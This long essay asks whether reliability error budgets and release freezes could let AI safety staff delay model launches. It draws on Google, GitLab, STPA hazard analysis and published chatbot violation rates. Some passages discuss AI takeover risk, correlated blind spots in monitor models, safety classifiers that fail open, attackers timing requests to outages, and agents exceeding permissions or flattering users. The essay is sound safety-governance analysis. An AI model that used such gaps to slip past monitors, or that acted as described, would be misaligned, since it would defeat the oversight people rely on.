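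Google's own guidance gives managers a respectable reason to loosen an objective they are missing. *Implementing SLOs* advises teams to do so whenever customers are satisfied, however much manual work the service needs. If customers are dissatisfied, the team should make its alerts more sensitive or fix the product. This makes sense, because an objective is supposed to reflect what users need. But the product manager usually owns the objective, and may also have a launch waiting.

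Google also lets a team label a strict target "aspirational", which means the team measures it but the policy requires no action if the service misses it. This is useful for a team that needs time to improve its service. A manager could also use the label to avoid enforcing an inconvenient objective.

A company could forbid changes to the objective during a freeze, but someone would have to enforce that rule too. Google warns that unless an organisation has committed to acting on the budget, the objective will be just another performance figure to report.

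### What GitLab does when a team overspends

GitLab runs a website where developers store, test and release their code. It publishes its internal handbook, so outsiders can see how another company has applied Google's idea. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* quotes Google's claim that an error budget takes the politics out of these negotiations, and adopts this as GitLab's goal too.

The target is 99.95% availability over 28 days, which allows about 20 minutes of failure. Every product team gets the same 20 minutes, regardless of its size or how many features it looks after. GitLab counts errors and slow responses together and converts the result into minutes:

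availability = (fast operations + operations without errors) / (operations checked for speed + operations checked for errors)

minutes spent = (1 − availability) × 28 × 24 × 60

Suppose a team's features handle 1,000,000 operations in 28 days, and GitLab checks each one for both speed and errors, making 2,000,000 checks. If 400 operations are too slow and 800 fail, availability is 1,998,800 / 2,000,000, or 99.94%. The team has spent about 24 minutes and is over budget.

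The infrastructure department sets the target, and product managers are usually accountable for staying within it. On the 4th of each month, GitLab circulates a report inside the company and expects teams that have overspent to comment. The consequences then depend on how much a team has spent and for how long:

| Spending in 28 days | What follows |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes or less | The team should understand where its errors came from, but needn't do anything else |
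| More than 20 minutes | The team commits to improving reliability, and feature work comes second |
| Over budget for three months in a row | Managers discuss the case, and the team may face further restrictions on feature work |

None of this automatically stops a release. The handbook doesn't specify how much feature work a team can do when that work "comes second", and even after three bad months the restrictions are optional. Managers have to argue each case, which is what Google wanted the budget to prevent.

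A team can also ask for a temporary exception. GitLab accepts several reasons, including an important business goal that doesn't directly affect the site's reliability, or repairs the team has planned but can't yet pay for. The handbook lists one exception, for a team working on the site's long-term capacity. That team's target is 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes of failure, more than four times the usual budget.

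Each exception needs approval from a product director and a senior infrastructure manager, so infrastructure has a veto. The veto matters little, though, because the penalty for overspending without an exception is so mild. GitLab seems to have built a good system for finding unreliable features and putting some pressure on their owners, but it hasn't given its reliability specialists the power to halt a launch, roughly as the sceptic would predict.

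### Objectives that management imposes

Alex Hidalgo and Brian Singer, both former Google employees, have watched many other companies try error budgets. They now work for Nobl9, which sells software for managing SLOs, so they benefit if companies find SLOs useful even without freezes. In *The One With SLOs*, an episode of Google's podcast, Hidalgo says that Google's first two SRE books spent far too long on the idea that a team should ship features while it has budget left and work on reliability when it doesn't. He thinks this worked very well for most teams at Google but is "not how things work in the real world".

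One reason is that a team may not own the failing code, so it can't stop the releases that cause the trouble. Singer has seen diagrams of banks' architecture in which a single login passes through 50 or 60 systems. Some companies tell Nobl9 that they could never carry out Google's version of error budgets, so they won't set objectives at all. In an article for Nobl9, Hidalgo also regrets that the first SRE book gives only one real use for the data, deciding whether to ship features.

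Executive support matters a great deal in these accounts. Singer describes companies where one team sets objectives and then traces its errors to another team's service, but the second team has no objectives and doesn't want any, and nobody with power over both teams has told it to care. He says it is shockingly common for a team to have some responsibility for an objective but none of the authority.

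Orders from above don't work well either. According to Singer, objectives succeed when the people who write and run the code also set them. When somebody else imposes them, teams create a few to satisfy the requirement and never look at them again. Nobl9 lost one of its earliest customers this way. The manager who had brought in the software badly wanted it to work, but nobody had explained to the engineers why they should use it.

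Singer's best example is an online retailer that began with only its two most important customer journeys and helped the teams responsible to write good objectives for them. When other directors saw the results, they wanted the same for their own teams. This complicates the sceptic's case, because it suggests that executives have to support a target the teams already accept, and can't make a number work just by demanding one. But Singer and Hidalgo are recalling their own customers, so we can't infer from their stories how common each outcome is.

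### Two decisions with no budget left

Hidalgo's own team once ignored its error budget. On the podcast SE Radio, he describes running the log collection system at Squarespace, a website-building company. Early in the pandemic, the system used up its budget and couldn't recover without new hardware. The team had ordered the hardware around March or April, but it didn't arrive until about August, and the team decided to disregard the budget until then. This was sensible, since a freeze wouldn't have made the hardware arrive sooner, but it shows how easily a team can set the rule aside when no one else has a say.

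He also tells a story that suggests the opposite. Engineers at one of his employers had spent three months planning a failover, which would switch a service to other machines. About a week beforehand, Hidalgo walked into their meeting and said that a recent incident had used up the error budget, so the failover was too risky. They were disappointed but agreed with him.

Nobody in this story orders the engineers to stop, so the number does seem to have influenced them on its own. But engineers presumably worry about outages more than a sales department does, and these engineers were giving up a technical exercise rather than a product launch, so they had less reason to resist.

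Hidalgo's general advice on SE Radio is "Don't ever be hard-line about anything", and he values error budgets mainly as better data for discussions. That may be right for most web services, but it is less useful to an AI safety team, which would want an error budget because it expects to be overruled in those discussions.

### What the surveys leave out

The available surveys don't show how often companies freeze releases. McCoy and Forsgren (2020), in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, surveyed 572 people for a joint project by Google and the publisher O'Reilly. Excluding about a tenth who chose none of the answers on offer, 90% of respondents with SLOs took some action when a service missed its target. For 55%, the only response was internal and non-disciplinary, which could mean anything from a meeting to a freeze.

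The newer surveys come from companies that sell monitoring software and benefit when reliability looks like a growing concern. Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) draws on answers from July and August 2025, and Dynatrace's *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering 2026* (2026) on a survey of business and technology leaders. Their figures for the use of SLOs are very far apart:

| Survey | People surveyed | Finding |
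|---|---|---|
| McCoy and Forsgren | 572 | 46% use SLOs |
| Catchpoint | 418 | 24% use SLOs or error budgets to detect or reduce slowdowns |
| Dynatrace | More than 900 | 89% use SLOs |

Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. Catchpoint asked only about slow performance, so a team that uses SLOs just for outages might not have counted itself. Dynatrace surveyed leaders, who may have a rosier view than their staff. Catchpoint found a similar difference over AI, with 60% of directors but only 38% of people without management duties saying it had reduced their organisation's repetitive work.

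Dynatrace also reports that 92% have executive support for SRE "to some degree". This is weak evidence of enforcement, because that wording could include an executive who praises reliability but approves every launch.

There seems to be no reliable figure for how many organisations have a written error budget policy, or how many have ever stopped a release because of one. The evidence from outside Google shows that a company can calculate an error budget without freezing releases when it runs out, but not how common this is.

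### Budgets without specialists

David Ferguson, who has led Google's Customer Reliability Engineering work, reduces error budgets to five steps in *SRE in practice*, an interview by Matthew Skelton of the consultancy Conflux. A team defines what matters to its users, measures it and sets limits, decides what to do when it reaches a limit, does what it said it would, and is open about its data and actions. None of these steps requires an SRE, which is why Skelton thinks a disciplined product team can follow them alone.

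The fourth step is the difficult one, and Ferguson offers no method for making a team keep its word. A team that breaks its word can carry on without SREs, because developers at Google should expect to run their own software, possibly forever. Ferguson says that if developers don't care about their reliability, SREs "shouldn't have to either".

Specialists therefore have less power than the idea of a launch freeze suggests. They have leverage over teams that want their help, but only management can give them the power to stop the others. SREs can reasonably walk away from a careless team, since its own product will suffer most, but AI safety staff can't, because a dangerous model might harm people who have never used it.

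### AI developers that plan to stop later

The sceptic's argument is especially strong against AI developers that intend to pause when development becomes dangerous. Under one plan for building very capable AI, each generation of models helps with the research that would make the next one safe. Before each new generation, the company's leaders ask whether it would be safe to train and run. If they aren't confident that it would be, they stop, perhaps indefinitely.

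Enforcing the budget requires people to be ready to stop when they have most reason to continue. The warning signs may be subtle, and managers are slow to notice evidence that would mean losing a major project. A long pause also leaves engineers without work, and if nobody has told them what happens next, they will worry about their jobs and press for a restart. Researchers who disagree with the pause can join a competitor and continue their work there. Staff who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the procedures.

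A company that hasn't dealt with these problems in advance will have to deal with them while arguing about a particular model. An error budget policy could help with some of them. Thurgood's policy specifies what developers work on during a freeze, and an AI company could also decide in advance what its researchers and product engineers would do during a pause. Web teams also get practice because they can run out of budget over something minor, whereas an AI company will have had none if its first pause comes with its first truly dangerous model.

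But other work will seem more urgent, so whoever prepares all this will need the chief executive's clear support to get it done. The policy is supposed to provide that authority, but again management has to provide it first.

### How much a developer will give up

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers a way to think about the limits of that support. It assumes that a developer will sacrifice only so much of a model's usefulness to make it safer, and calls this amount the "safety budget". This differs from an error budget, which is how many failures a company will tolerate.

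In this model, people who want more safety can either invent precautions that require less sacrifice or persuade the developer to sacrifice more. The model works best when the developer shares their concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. It can also work when the developer cares much less about the risk, if employees can bargain directly, for instance by threatening to resign. The company agrees to a limited total sacrifice, and the employees choose the changes that improve safety most within that limit.

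Suppose a developer will accept a 10% loss of usefulness. Better monitoring would reduce usefulness by 2% and remove 30% of the risk, and a slower rollout would reduce usefulness by another 5% and remove a further 20% of the risk. A long pause would reduce usefulness by 15% and remove 60% of the risk. The employees should ask for the monitoring and the slower rollout, which together reduce usefulness by 7%. The pause would remove more risk than both combined, but the developer won't accept a 15% loss.

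If developers behave this way, a freeze rule will last only as long as freezes cause little disruption. Everyone might sign it in good faith, expecting delays of a few days, and then abandon it when it threatened the year's most important release.

Redwood Research also says its model fails when a company is under pressure from people with other beliefs, because the company will try to satisfy those people, which may not make its AI systems much safer. If it fears criticism from employees who haven't thought carefully about the risks, it will choose the measures that impress them. If outside assessors have to defend their conclusions to an audience, the company will concentrate on whatever they can easily defend. Whether it adopts a measure then depends less on how much the measure burdens the company and more on whether people can understand it and check that it has been carried out.

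An error budget might do well under these conditions, because anyone can see that a count has passed its limit. But the company may count whatever is easy to count. Redwood has a similar worry about laws that would cap the yearly risk of AI systems taking over. It expects developers to impose risks of 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would think insane if they believed the numbers. Redwood would therefore suspect that a company claiming to be under the cap had got its risk assessment wrong.

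### What a written rule adds

The sceptic treats executive support as something that SREs either have or lack, but it is usually a matter of degree. Executives may be willing to accept some delay for the sake of safety, only not quite enough. A written rule can make up the difference, because they would have to break it openly. A freeze should therefore hold if:

cost of the freeze < what management would pay for the added safety + cost of overruling the rule

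Suppose a delay would cost $5M and the executives think the added safety is worth $3M. Without a policy, they would launch. If breaking a policy they had signed would cost them another $4M, perhaps because valuable staff would resign, they would wait. But they would still launch if the delay would cost $50M.

Overruling a release freeze is hard partly because someone has to ask for it. Under Thurgood's policy, releases have already stopped by the time a dispute reaches the chief technology officer, so the product manager has to meet with the officer and make a good case for resuming them.

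A written record also discourages exceptions. At GitLab, a team that wants one has to explain the problem, name a date for reviewing it, and get approval from two managers. If the site later fails, everyone can see who agreed to the extra risk. Hilton and colleagues' "silver bullet" is similar, since every use leads to a postmortem.

A rule also extends executives' authority to decisions they take no part in. The sceptic is probably right that the number needed executive backing at first, but once developers at Google stopped appealing, SREs could halt releases without involving an executive each time. But if an executive lets one popular feature through without a good explanation, the next product manager will expect the same treatment, and SREs may again need an executive to halt a release.

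An error budget can therefore strengthen weak management support, but it does almost nothing for specialists who have no support, because managers can overrule them without consequence. For AI safety staff, the budget's effect would depend largely on who knew that it had run out. If only the safety team and two executives knew, the executives could approve the release or loosen the limit at very little risk to themselves.

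## The case that some losses cannot be budgeted

An error budget requires a company to decide how many failures it will tolerate, and for some kinds of failure Google now tolerates none. In December 2024, Falzone and Treynor Sloss wrote that error budgets had worked well for web services that mostly kept no information between requests, but that Google's current products can also cause losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches, data loss and regulatory violations. This was a significant concession from Treynor Sloss, who had promoted error budgets for years.

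### A budget of zero

With an objective of 100%, the formula gives a budget of 1 − 1 = 0, but the rest of the policy doesn't work. The burn rate is undefined because it divides by the budget, and engineers get no warning because there is no budget to use up gradually. Under Thurgood's policy, the first privacy breach would stop releases for four weeks, but the private information would already be out. As with any target of 100%, a team that took the zero literally could never release anything.

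Google's earlier writing already made exceptions, such as the pacemaker Treynor Sloss mentioned in his interview with Google. Some arithmetic suggests why. A heart beats roughly 100,000 times a day, so a pacemaker with a target of 99.999% could miss about one beat a day, which the patient might never notice. It could also meet the target if it stopped for five minutes in a row once a year, which could kill a patient who depended on it. Both patterns use the same budget, so the main problem is that the budget counts missed beats without regard to whether they are consecutive.

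Google's chapter on risk contains the same idea, that a low, steady rate of failures and an occasional complete outage can produce the same number of errors but harm a business very differently. The contacts app leak is the extreme case, because Google would rather take the whole app down than let the leak continue.

*Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, another chapter of the first SRE book, explains that Google can use error budgets because most of its products don't put lives directly at risk. One of Google's engineers had been a safety consultant in the British nuclear industry, where the danger to workers and neighbours means zero tolerance for failure. Nuclear plants have a series of failsafes that halt operations before a serious incident can develop, whereas an error budget halts releases only after users have had errors. Falzone and Treynor Sloss have in effect put some of Google's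 own products in the category the book mostly reserved for other industries.

### Accidents without broken parts

They propose handling such losses with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s. Engineers traditionally explain an accident as a chain of failures and try to break the chain, for instance by adding a spare component. Leveson objects that accidents also happen when every component works as designed.

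Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander in the *STPA Handbook*. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, the leg sensors produced false signals, as engineers would have expected. But nobody had written these signals into the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Leveson also distrusts the probabilities that engineers calculate for chains of failures. Engineers assume in these calculations that failures occur at random in a stable pattern, and she argues that software and people don't behave that way. One manufacturer estimated that a cell in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Anyone who replaces a budget of zero with a very small estimated risk could underestimate the risk in the same way.

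STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on some process and gets feedback about the result. Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for weaknesses in this arrangement before an accident, in four steps:

1. They decide which losses to prevent, and which hazard states could lead to them.
2. They draw the system as a set of controllers, showing what each one controls and what feedback it gets.
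3. They ask when each control action would be unsafe.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, for example through wrong feedback.

A hazard state is a condition of the whole system that leads to a loss if circumstances turn unfavourable. A nuclear plant that has released radioactive material is in a hazard state even if the wind blows it away from the nearest city. Engineers can't control the wind, so they concentrate on preventing the release. They also plan for prevention to fail. For example, if two aircraft come too close, something has to detect this and prevent a collision.

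A system can stay in a hazard state for weeks or months before anything goes wrong, which gives engineers time to get it out, but only if they know about the hazard.

### The 2021 quota incident

Google limits the computing resources that each internal service may use. A program called the quota rightsizer finds services that consistently use less than their quota and lowers their limits. This saves money, but a service will fail if the program cuts its quota too far.

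STPA has four categories of unsafe control action. The second example in the table comes from Falzone and Treynor Sloss, and the other three are hypothetical.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the quota rightsizer |
|---|---|
| A necessary action doesn't happen | It leaves an oversized quota alone, so another service can't get the resources it needs |
| The action is wrong or inadequate | It cuts a quota below what the service is using |
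| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It makes a reasonable cut just before a busy holiday |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | It keeps cutting after the service has nothing to spare |

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) defines the second kind more broadly, as any case where taking the action causes a hazard. This also covers a command that is correct in itself but dangerous in the circumstances.

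The second kind caused a significant outage at Google in 2021:

1. The rightsizer received incorrect feedback about how much a critical infrastructure service was using.
2. Working exactly as designed, it calculated a new quota far below what the service needed.
3. As a precaution, the system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could step in if the figure was wrong.
4. The system never told anyone that the reduction was pending.
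5. The reduction took effect and the service ran short of resources.

During those weeks the service still had its old quota, so the pending cut caused no errors, and an error budget would have shown no problem until the outage began. Google's engineers had focused on how the rightsizer adjusted quotas and had given much less attention to the complicated calculation of each service's usage that it relied on. According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, the improvements they found involved redesigning other parts of the system, and a different objective for the rightsizer wouldn't have helped.

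An outage is easier to explain afterwards than to predict, so this case isn't strong evidence for STPA. Google has since provided better evidence by analysing some of its most complex systems and finding hundreds of dangerous scenarios before they led to an outage. Each analysis took some engineer-weeks. But Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't estimate how many of these scenarios would ever have happened, or how many an ordinary review would have caught.

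Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, and cost much less. They advocate the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Google's commitment is also a little unclear. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that its SREs have "embraced" STAMP, but Google describes itself as "exploring" it on a web page that lists talks from 2025.

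### Whether small failures predict disasters

The software engineer Lorin Hochstein had already made a broader criticism in *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich*, published on Surfing Complexity. Heinrich worked for an American insurance company and studied thousands of workplace accident claims in the 1920s. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If the ratio is fixed, a company that halves its minor accidents will also halve its major ones.

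Hochstein thinks error budgets also depend on the unstated assumption that small and large incidents have the same causes. A team learns mostly about small incidents from its budget, because near misses don't use any of it and a major outage outweighs everything else. If large incidents have different causes, the team can meet its objective every month without becoming any less likely to have a disaster, which would do far more damage.

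He supports this with four counterexamples from Sidney Dekker's book *Foundations of Safety Science*. One is the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which won a government safety award in 2008 and had gone six years without an injury or incident when it exploded in 2010. This shows that an operation with a clean record can still be very dangerous, but a single case doesn't show how often that happens.

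The second example is a 2000 study by Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, who found that airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a lower risk of killing their passengers. This is a good reason not to choose an airline by its incident count, but it doesn't show that incidents are harmless, because careful airlines may report more of them. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one or two can determine an airline's ranking.

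In 1998, Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found a similar pattern in Finnish construction, where higher accident rates went with fewer deaths. Reporting could again explain some of this, since an employer can overlook a sprained ankle but not a death. Even so, anyone who used recorded accidents to judge the risk of a death would have been misled.

In a 2017 study, Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty compared British construction companies and found more major injuries and deaths at those with an explicit zero-accident policy. Companies with especially dangerous projects may be more likely to adopt such a policy, which could explain the difference. But a zero target could also do harm if workers hid small accidents to protect the record and managers learned less as a result. The finding should worry supporters of a zero error budget at least as much as it worries Heinrich's followers.

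These examples make it hard to believe in one fixed ratio for every workplace. They don't show what happens when a company removes a particular cause of small failures, and none of them involves software. If Google checked every settings change before it spread, it would probably prevent both small and large outages caused by such changes. But fixing the bug that hides profile pictures would not stop contacts from leaking. People also argue about Heinrich without knowing much about his work, according to *Preventing Industrial Accidents*, a book that reappraises him.

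Hochstein's criticism applies more to how companies interpret an error budget than to the freeze itself. A freeze can limit the number of errors whether or not small errors predict large ones. The mistake is to treat an unused budget as proof that the service can tolerate more risk. Google comes close to encouraging this when it tells teams to use what they have left. While the quota reduction was pending in 2021, a team with a full budget would have felt free to launch.

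Hochstein would rather have engineers follow up "signals", such as a near miss or an offhand remark in a chat, though this takes a lot of work. When his own team once tried to release a fix, it ran into a second bug that had been in its code for ten days. He wrote a long account of the incident, but only worked out months later why the bug had stayed hidden. Such signals may well reveal dangers that an error count misses, but they give specialists little power, because nobody has agreed in advance to delay a launch over a remark in a chat.

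### Written tolerances for AI

AI researchers have also argued about whether anyone can specify acceptable failure in advance. Joshua Achiam, who has led mission alignment at OpenAI, argued on Twitter in 2021 that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI were foolish to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he proposed writing hundreds of pages that would specify, for each use of an AI system, how it should behave and an acceptable level of error, much like an SLO.

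*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply to him by an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm. Colleagues there knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They had detailed models that predicted it would work, and they compared these with measurements from many kinds of test.

The reply argues that nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a capable person can. Suppose an AGI founded and ran a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody, not even Bezos, could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. The AGI would likewise be valuable because it would do things its owners hadn't thought of.

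The physicist argues that a clever AGI told to obey the letter of a list of prohibitions, such as not breaking the law, will find loopholes however long the list is. If it could be trusted to follow the spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would be enough. Nobody yet knows how to build a system that reliably follows either the letter or the spirit.

The physicist thinks AI developers need these engineering practices, and considers them the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time. The physicist's colleagues built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe that worked on its first trip through the sun's outer atmosphere, which they couldn't reproduce on Earth. AI developers also can't safely rehearse the moment when AI systems first get a chance to seize power permanently, and they are racing towards it with far less understanding than the instrument's builders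 had.

Several readers suggested ways around the problem. One was to aim for 99.99% reliability on much narrower tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of hack. The physicist compared this to testing a car on a dry indoor track at under 10 km/h and then driving it fast in cold rain.

This comparison is more damaging to pre-release tests than to an error budget, which counts failures in actual use. If customers began using a chatbot in ways that nobody had tested, the resulting failures would use up the budget. But the developer must be able to tolerate those first failures while it learns from them. Achiam's tolerances therefore seem reasonable for the everyday behaviour of AI products, and another reader pointed out that developers already write long specifications for this. The tolerances are much less useful against irreversible harm.

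Another reader hoped to get reliability by combining many AI systems, as engineers do with unreliable components. Suppose 0.1% of an AI agent's actions are harmful, and a second agent checks them all and misses 0.1% of the harmful ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, one action in a million does harm. If they are copies of the same model with exactly the same blind spots, the second misses every harmful action and the rate stays at 0.1%. Leveson and Thomas name independence as one of the conditions for analysing a system part by part, and copies of one model are unlikely to meet it.

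Another suggestion was to use STPA itself to specify the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. This partly avoids the Bezos problem, because a company doesn't need to know what an AI agent will do next to decide that the agent should never be able to read private messages and send data outside the company at the same time. But somebody still has to recognise that combination as dangerous, which gets harder as the agent becomes able to do things nobody expected.

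### Separate budgets and absolute rules

A company might also keep the error budget but stop adding unlike failures together. Giving worse failures more weight doesn't solve the problem. If the contacts app had a monthly budget of 1,000 errors and counted a leak as 500, it could leak twice a month and still meet its objective, provided nothing else went wrong.

A separate budget for each level of severity would prevent this. The app might be allowed 1,000 missing pictures, ten lost address changes and no leaks. Google describes doing something similar with storage. It runs one storage system as two kinds of cluster, and the less responsive kind may cost only 10–50% as much as the other. It also suggests keeping data that protects users' privacy in more dependable storage than optional data.

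Someone would then have to decide how severe each failure was. If a bug showed strangers a user's name but not their phone number, the developers might call it minor and the privacy specialists might call it a leak. Critics writing for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, find SLOs hard to use when success isn't a simple yes or no. A company could reduce these disputes by defining its categories in advance, but it wouldn't end them. A team limited to one or two serious failures would also get almost no warning before it reached the limit.

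For the worst category, the company could have an absolute rule alongside the ordinary budget, but the two can conflict. Suppose the contacts app receives 1,000,000 requests every 28 days and Google takes it offline for three hours to stop a leak. About 4,500 requests fail, more than four times the budget, and Thurgood's policy would stop ordinary releases for the next four weeks. An engineer who knew this might hesitate to take the app down. The policy should therefore exclude downtime the team chooses in order to prevent a worse loss.

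The exemption for urgent security fixes, which also appears in Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, already puts security above the budget by letting those fixes ship after the budget is spent. An absolute rule would also have to stop a release when plenty of budget was left.

Such a rule is more useful if it applies to a hazard state. A team can only find out that it has broken a rule against outages after an outage, but it can check beforehand whether a service's owner has approved a pending quota reduction. Requiring this approval before any large reduction takes effect would probably have prevented the 2021 outage, as long as the owner looked at the figure.

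Employees also need to be able to admit breaking the rule, or the company could end up like the builders that may have hidden their small accidents. Aviation and maritime staff in Britain can report near misses confidentially, as Google notes in its survey of other industries, and the scheme's operators publish analyses of them.

### Whether hazard analysis can stop a launch

Hazard analysis, as Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe it, doesn't give SREs the right to stop a launch. Engineers addressed the scenarios they found with a mix of quick fixes and longer projects, using Google's regular planning process partly to limit cost and disruption. This is probably sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a budget of zero. If Google really tolerated no privacy breaches, it would stop every launch that had a known way of causing one.

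An SRE with a dangerous scenario also has a weaker case than one with an overspent budget, because a scenario is only a prediction and the developers can argue that it is far-fetched. An analysis can turn up hundreds of scenarios, and the company can't stop for all of them. Somebody has to rank them, so the SREs and developers are arguing about individual risks again.

STPA doesn't settle who ranks the losses. Leveson and Thomas leave the choice of losses to people with a stake in the system, and accept that management, regulators or customers may define them. If management leaves a loss off the list, the specialists will have trouble using the analysis to object.

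A company could apply STPA to its own launch decisions, because the method treats managers as controllers too. Approving a release while safety tests are still running would be unsafe, and so would ending a freeze too soon. Falzone and Treynor Sloss quote four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a model of the system, a way to observe it and a way to affect it. Safety staff who test an AI model but can't delay its release meet only the first three. The analysis would show that they lack control, but management would still have to give it to them.

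Some financial firms decide when to shut down a system without using an error budget. John Li, a Google SRE who used to work at a company that traded with its own money, told Google that such firms have an enforcement team separate from the traders. If a system behaves abnormally, the team shuts it down first, and nobody else can restart it, however much profit the traders are missing. The firms have good reason to accept the missed profit, since faulty software at Knight Capital lost $440M in a few hours in 2012.

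Halting trading is also relatively safe, because a firm can't lose money on trades it doesn't make. Shutting down a pacemaker or an air traffic control system would be far more dangerous. An AI developer that holds back a new model is usually closer to the trading firm, because its customers can keep using the old one.

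## Whether harmful AI behaviour can be counted like failed requests

An AI developer could forbid the worst harms outright and still set an error budget for the lesser ones that its models cause every day. Like a web service, it would first need an indicator. Four seem practical:

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard availability | Requests that the safety classifiers checked in time | Requests that they should have checked | Reliability engineers |
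| Policy violations | Conversations in which the model broke the content rules | All conversations, in millions | Safety staff, with another model as grader |
| Unauthorised actions | Tasks in which an agent exceeded its permissions | All agent tasks, in millions | Safety or security staff, with an automated monitor |
| Time to correct a fault | Known faults corrected within a target time | All known faults | Whoever keeps the incident log |

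### Whether the safeguards are running

A safety classifier is a program, usually an AI model itself, that checks requests or replies and blocks those that break the rules. Its availability is easy to count because it either returns a result in time or doesn't. Anthropic's job advertisement *Staff + Senior Software Engineer, AI Reliability* is for engineers whose duties include helping to keep these safeguards running. The company calls this work critical to both the site's reliability and its safety commitments. The engineers also develop SLOs for the servers that run its models, so an SLO for the safeguards would be a small extension of that work.

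If a classifier fails and the system refuses every request it can't check, the failure is an outage and uses up the ordinary error budget, so product teams will want reliable safeguards too. If the system lets unchecked requests through instead, users notice nothing, and the problem will show up only in a separate count.

A classifier can also be available but wrong. Todd Underwood, who founded Google's SRE group for machine learning and later led reliability at Anthropic, argues in Google's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood* that the only possible objective for such systems is the quality of what the model does for the user. His example is a payment service whose fraud detector runs perfectly but labels every transaction as fraud. The service can't accept any payments, so the effect is the same as an outage. He says live safety checks can fail in the same way and disable every user's session.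 The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because a classifier that approved everything would have perfect availability and draw few complaints.

Suppose 100 in every million requests are dangerous, and the classifiers are available for 99.9% of requests. On average, 0.1 dangerous requests per million will get through because the classifiers are down. If the classifiers also miss a fifth of the dangerous requests they check, about 20 more will get through. An availability budget would then count only about 0.5% of the dangerous requests that get through, though the share would be higher if attackers learned to wait for outages.

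The denominator can also be wrong. If a company forgot to connect one of its platforms to the safeguards, that platform's requests might be missing from both halves of the ratio, and availability would still look perfect. Anthropic seems aware of this risk. Its job listing *Staff+ Site Reliability Engineer, Safeguards ML Infra* is for someone who will verify that the right safeguards are "provably live" on each model and each platform. Another listing, *Staff Software Engineer, Cloud Inference Safeguards*, is for an engineer who will make sure the company monitors every request it serves through cloud partners, where it currently sees less than on its own service.

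### Violations in ordinary conversations

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures for how often its models break the rules. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used GPT-5 to grade replies from four successive models for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are some of the rates they found, converted to violations per million replies:

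| Kind of violation | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 694 | 530 | 887 | 1,102 |
| Harassment | 320 | 704 | 560 | 634 |
| Hate | 114 | 380 | 178 | 390 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 352 | 197 | 249 | 159 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 310 | 236 | 132 | 114 |
| Self-harm | 56 | 55 | 50 | 37 |
| Extremism | 1 | 20 | 8 | 46 |

Most of these violations are common enough for an error budget. With hundreds of cases per million replies, a developer would quickly notice if the rate doubled. But a single budget for all of them would hide changes in individual categories. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the rate for hate more than tripled, while the rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell by almost two thirds.

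Gajjala (2026), in *Building SRE Error Budgets for AI/ML Workloads*, proposes separate budgets for a similar reason. He would give a machine-learning service one each for infrastructure, model accuracy, data quality and fairness to different groups. Executives could see a combined score, but a good score would never excuse exceeding any of the four budgets. His advice comes from his own experience as an engineer, and he doesn't test separate budgets against a single one.

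The choice of denominator also changes the result. If GPT-5.4's 634 harassing replies per million were spread evenly, about 12,600 in every million 20-reply conversations would contain at least one. A product team would probably prefer to report the per-reply figure. The two sides would have to agree on the denominator before they set the budget.

The figures also leave out a good deal of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime might well refuse that permission.

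The definition of a violation is also hard to keep fixed. Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, a technical lead on the safety team for Google's Gemini models, used to work on search, where he found the line between safety and quality fairly clear. In Google's *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, he calls the definition of safety for a chatbot "very squishy". For example, he isn't sure whether a model that flatters its users has a safety problem or a quality problem. His team can't predict every way a model might fail, so it has to settle part of the definition as new cases appear.

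This means the count in an error budget can rise because the rules have changed. If a company decides in June that flattery is a violation, its June figures will look worse than May's even if the model is the same. The product team could reasonably object to a freeze on those grounds. The company could wait until the next budget period to apply the new definition, but then it would knowingly leave some harm out of the count for a few weeks.

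Ferreira's colleague Parker Barnes, a product manager, adds that complaints through the app and on social media give the company "very partial" information about what users experience. Even the full logs are hard to interpret, Barnes says, because a conversation may depend on what the user said in earlier sessions.

The count can also be wrong. Williams and colleagues first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 740 per million replies, when it was 2,677. The error made their own method look better, and they published a correction. A mistake of that size could easily start or prevent a freeze, so both sides would need access to the data behind the count.

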